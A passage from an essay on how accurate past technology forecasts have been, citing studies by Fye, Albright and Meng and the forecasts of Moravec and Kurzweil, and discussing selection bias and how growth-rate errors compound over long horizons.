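Anecdotes like these depend on who chose them, but a few researchers have collected many old forecasts and scored them all. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues did this to test whether nine features of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only two had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods, and when they had shorter horizons. Experts were good at predicting whether something would happen, but quantitative methods gave better estimates of when. Forecasters were as likely to predict events too late as too early, and they were more accurate about computers than about most other technologies.

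Richard Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) found the same advantage for computing over a much longer horizon. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright's panel judged that fewer than half had arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Albright attributed the difference to long, steady falls in cost. This is evidence that people could foresee the direction of computing three decades ahead. It is much weaker evidence that they could foresee the pace, since most items on the list would have counted as correct whether computers had become a thousand or a million times cheaper.

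Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert judgement with extrapolation in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*. They took experts' earlier forecasts of energy technology costs, generated matching forecasts from models based on Moore's and Wright's laws, and checked both against costs in 2019. The models were more accurate, although the experts tended to be more confident, giving narrower ranges for future costs.

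Yet both methods underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because policies and markets had changed the whole energy sector. Here choices made costs fall faster than the extrapolated trend, whereas heat kept clock speeds far below their trend. A forecaster who corrected for one of these errors by always predicting faster progress, or always slower, would have made the other worse.

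### How few forecasts span decades

Most of the forecasts above have horizons of 15 years or less. Among those for a measured quantity of computing, only Moravec's and Kurzweil's cover twenty years or more, and their periods overlap so much that they amount to little more than one test. The forecast that assumed a steady growth rate passed by a generous measure, and the one that assumed an accelerating rate failed. Farmer and Lafond also had few long data series on which to test their error model.

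The record is also biased toward forecasts that make good stories. If 64 people each guess every year whether progress will speed up or slow down, on average one of them will be right six years running by luck alone, and people will remember that person. Moore had an argument and not just luck, but nobody collected the other forecasts that engineers published in 1965, so we can't infer from Moore's success how often such forecasts succeed. People also remember failures selectively. Speakers at industry conferences like to recall premature predictions of the end of Moore's law, but they have less reason to recall Pollack's chart, which was right.

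The length of a forecast also matters, because errors in the growth rate compound. Kurzweil's 240-fold miss over 22 years corresponds to overstating each year's growth factor by about 28%. Over three years, the same annual error would have produced a twofold miss, which the choice of graphics card could explain. OpenAI's 2018 estimate that training compute doubled every 3.4 months rested on only about six years of data, and growth since 2020 has produced about two-thirds as many doublings per year.
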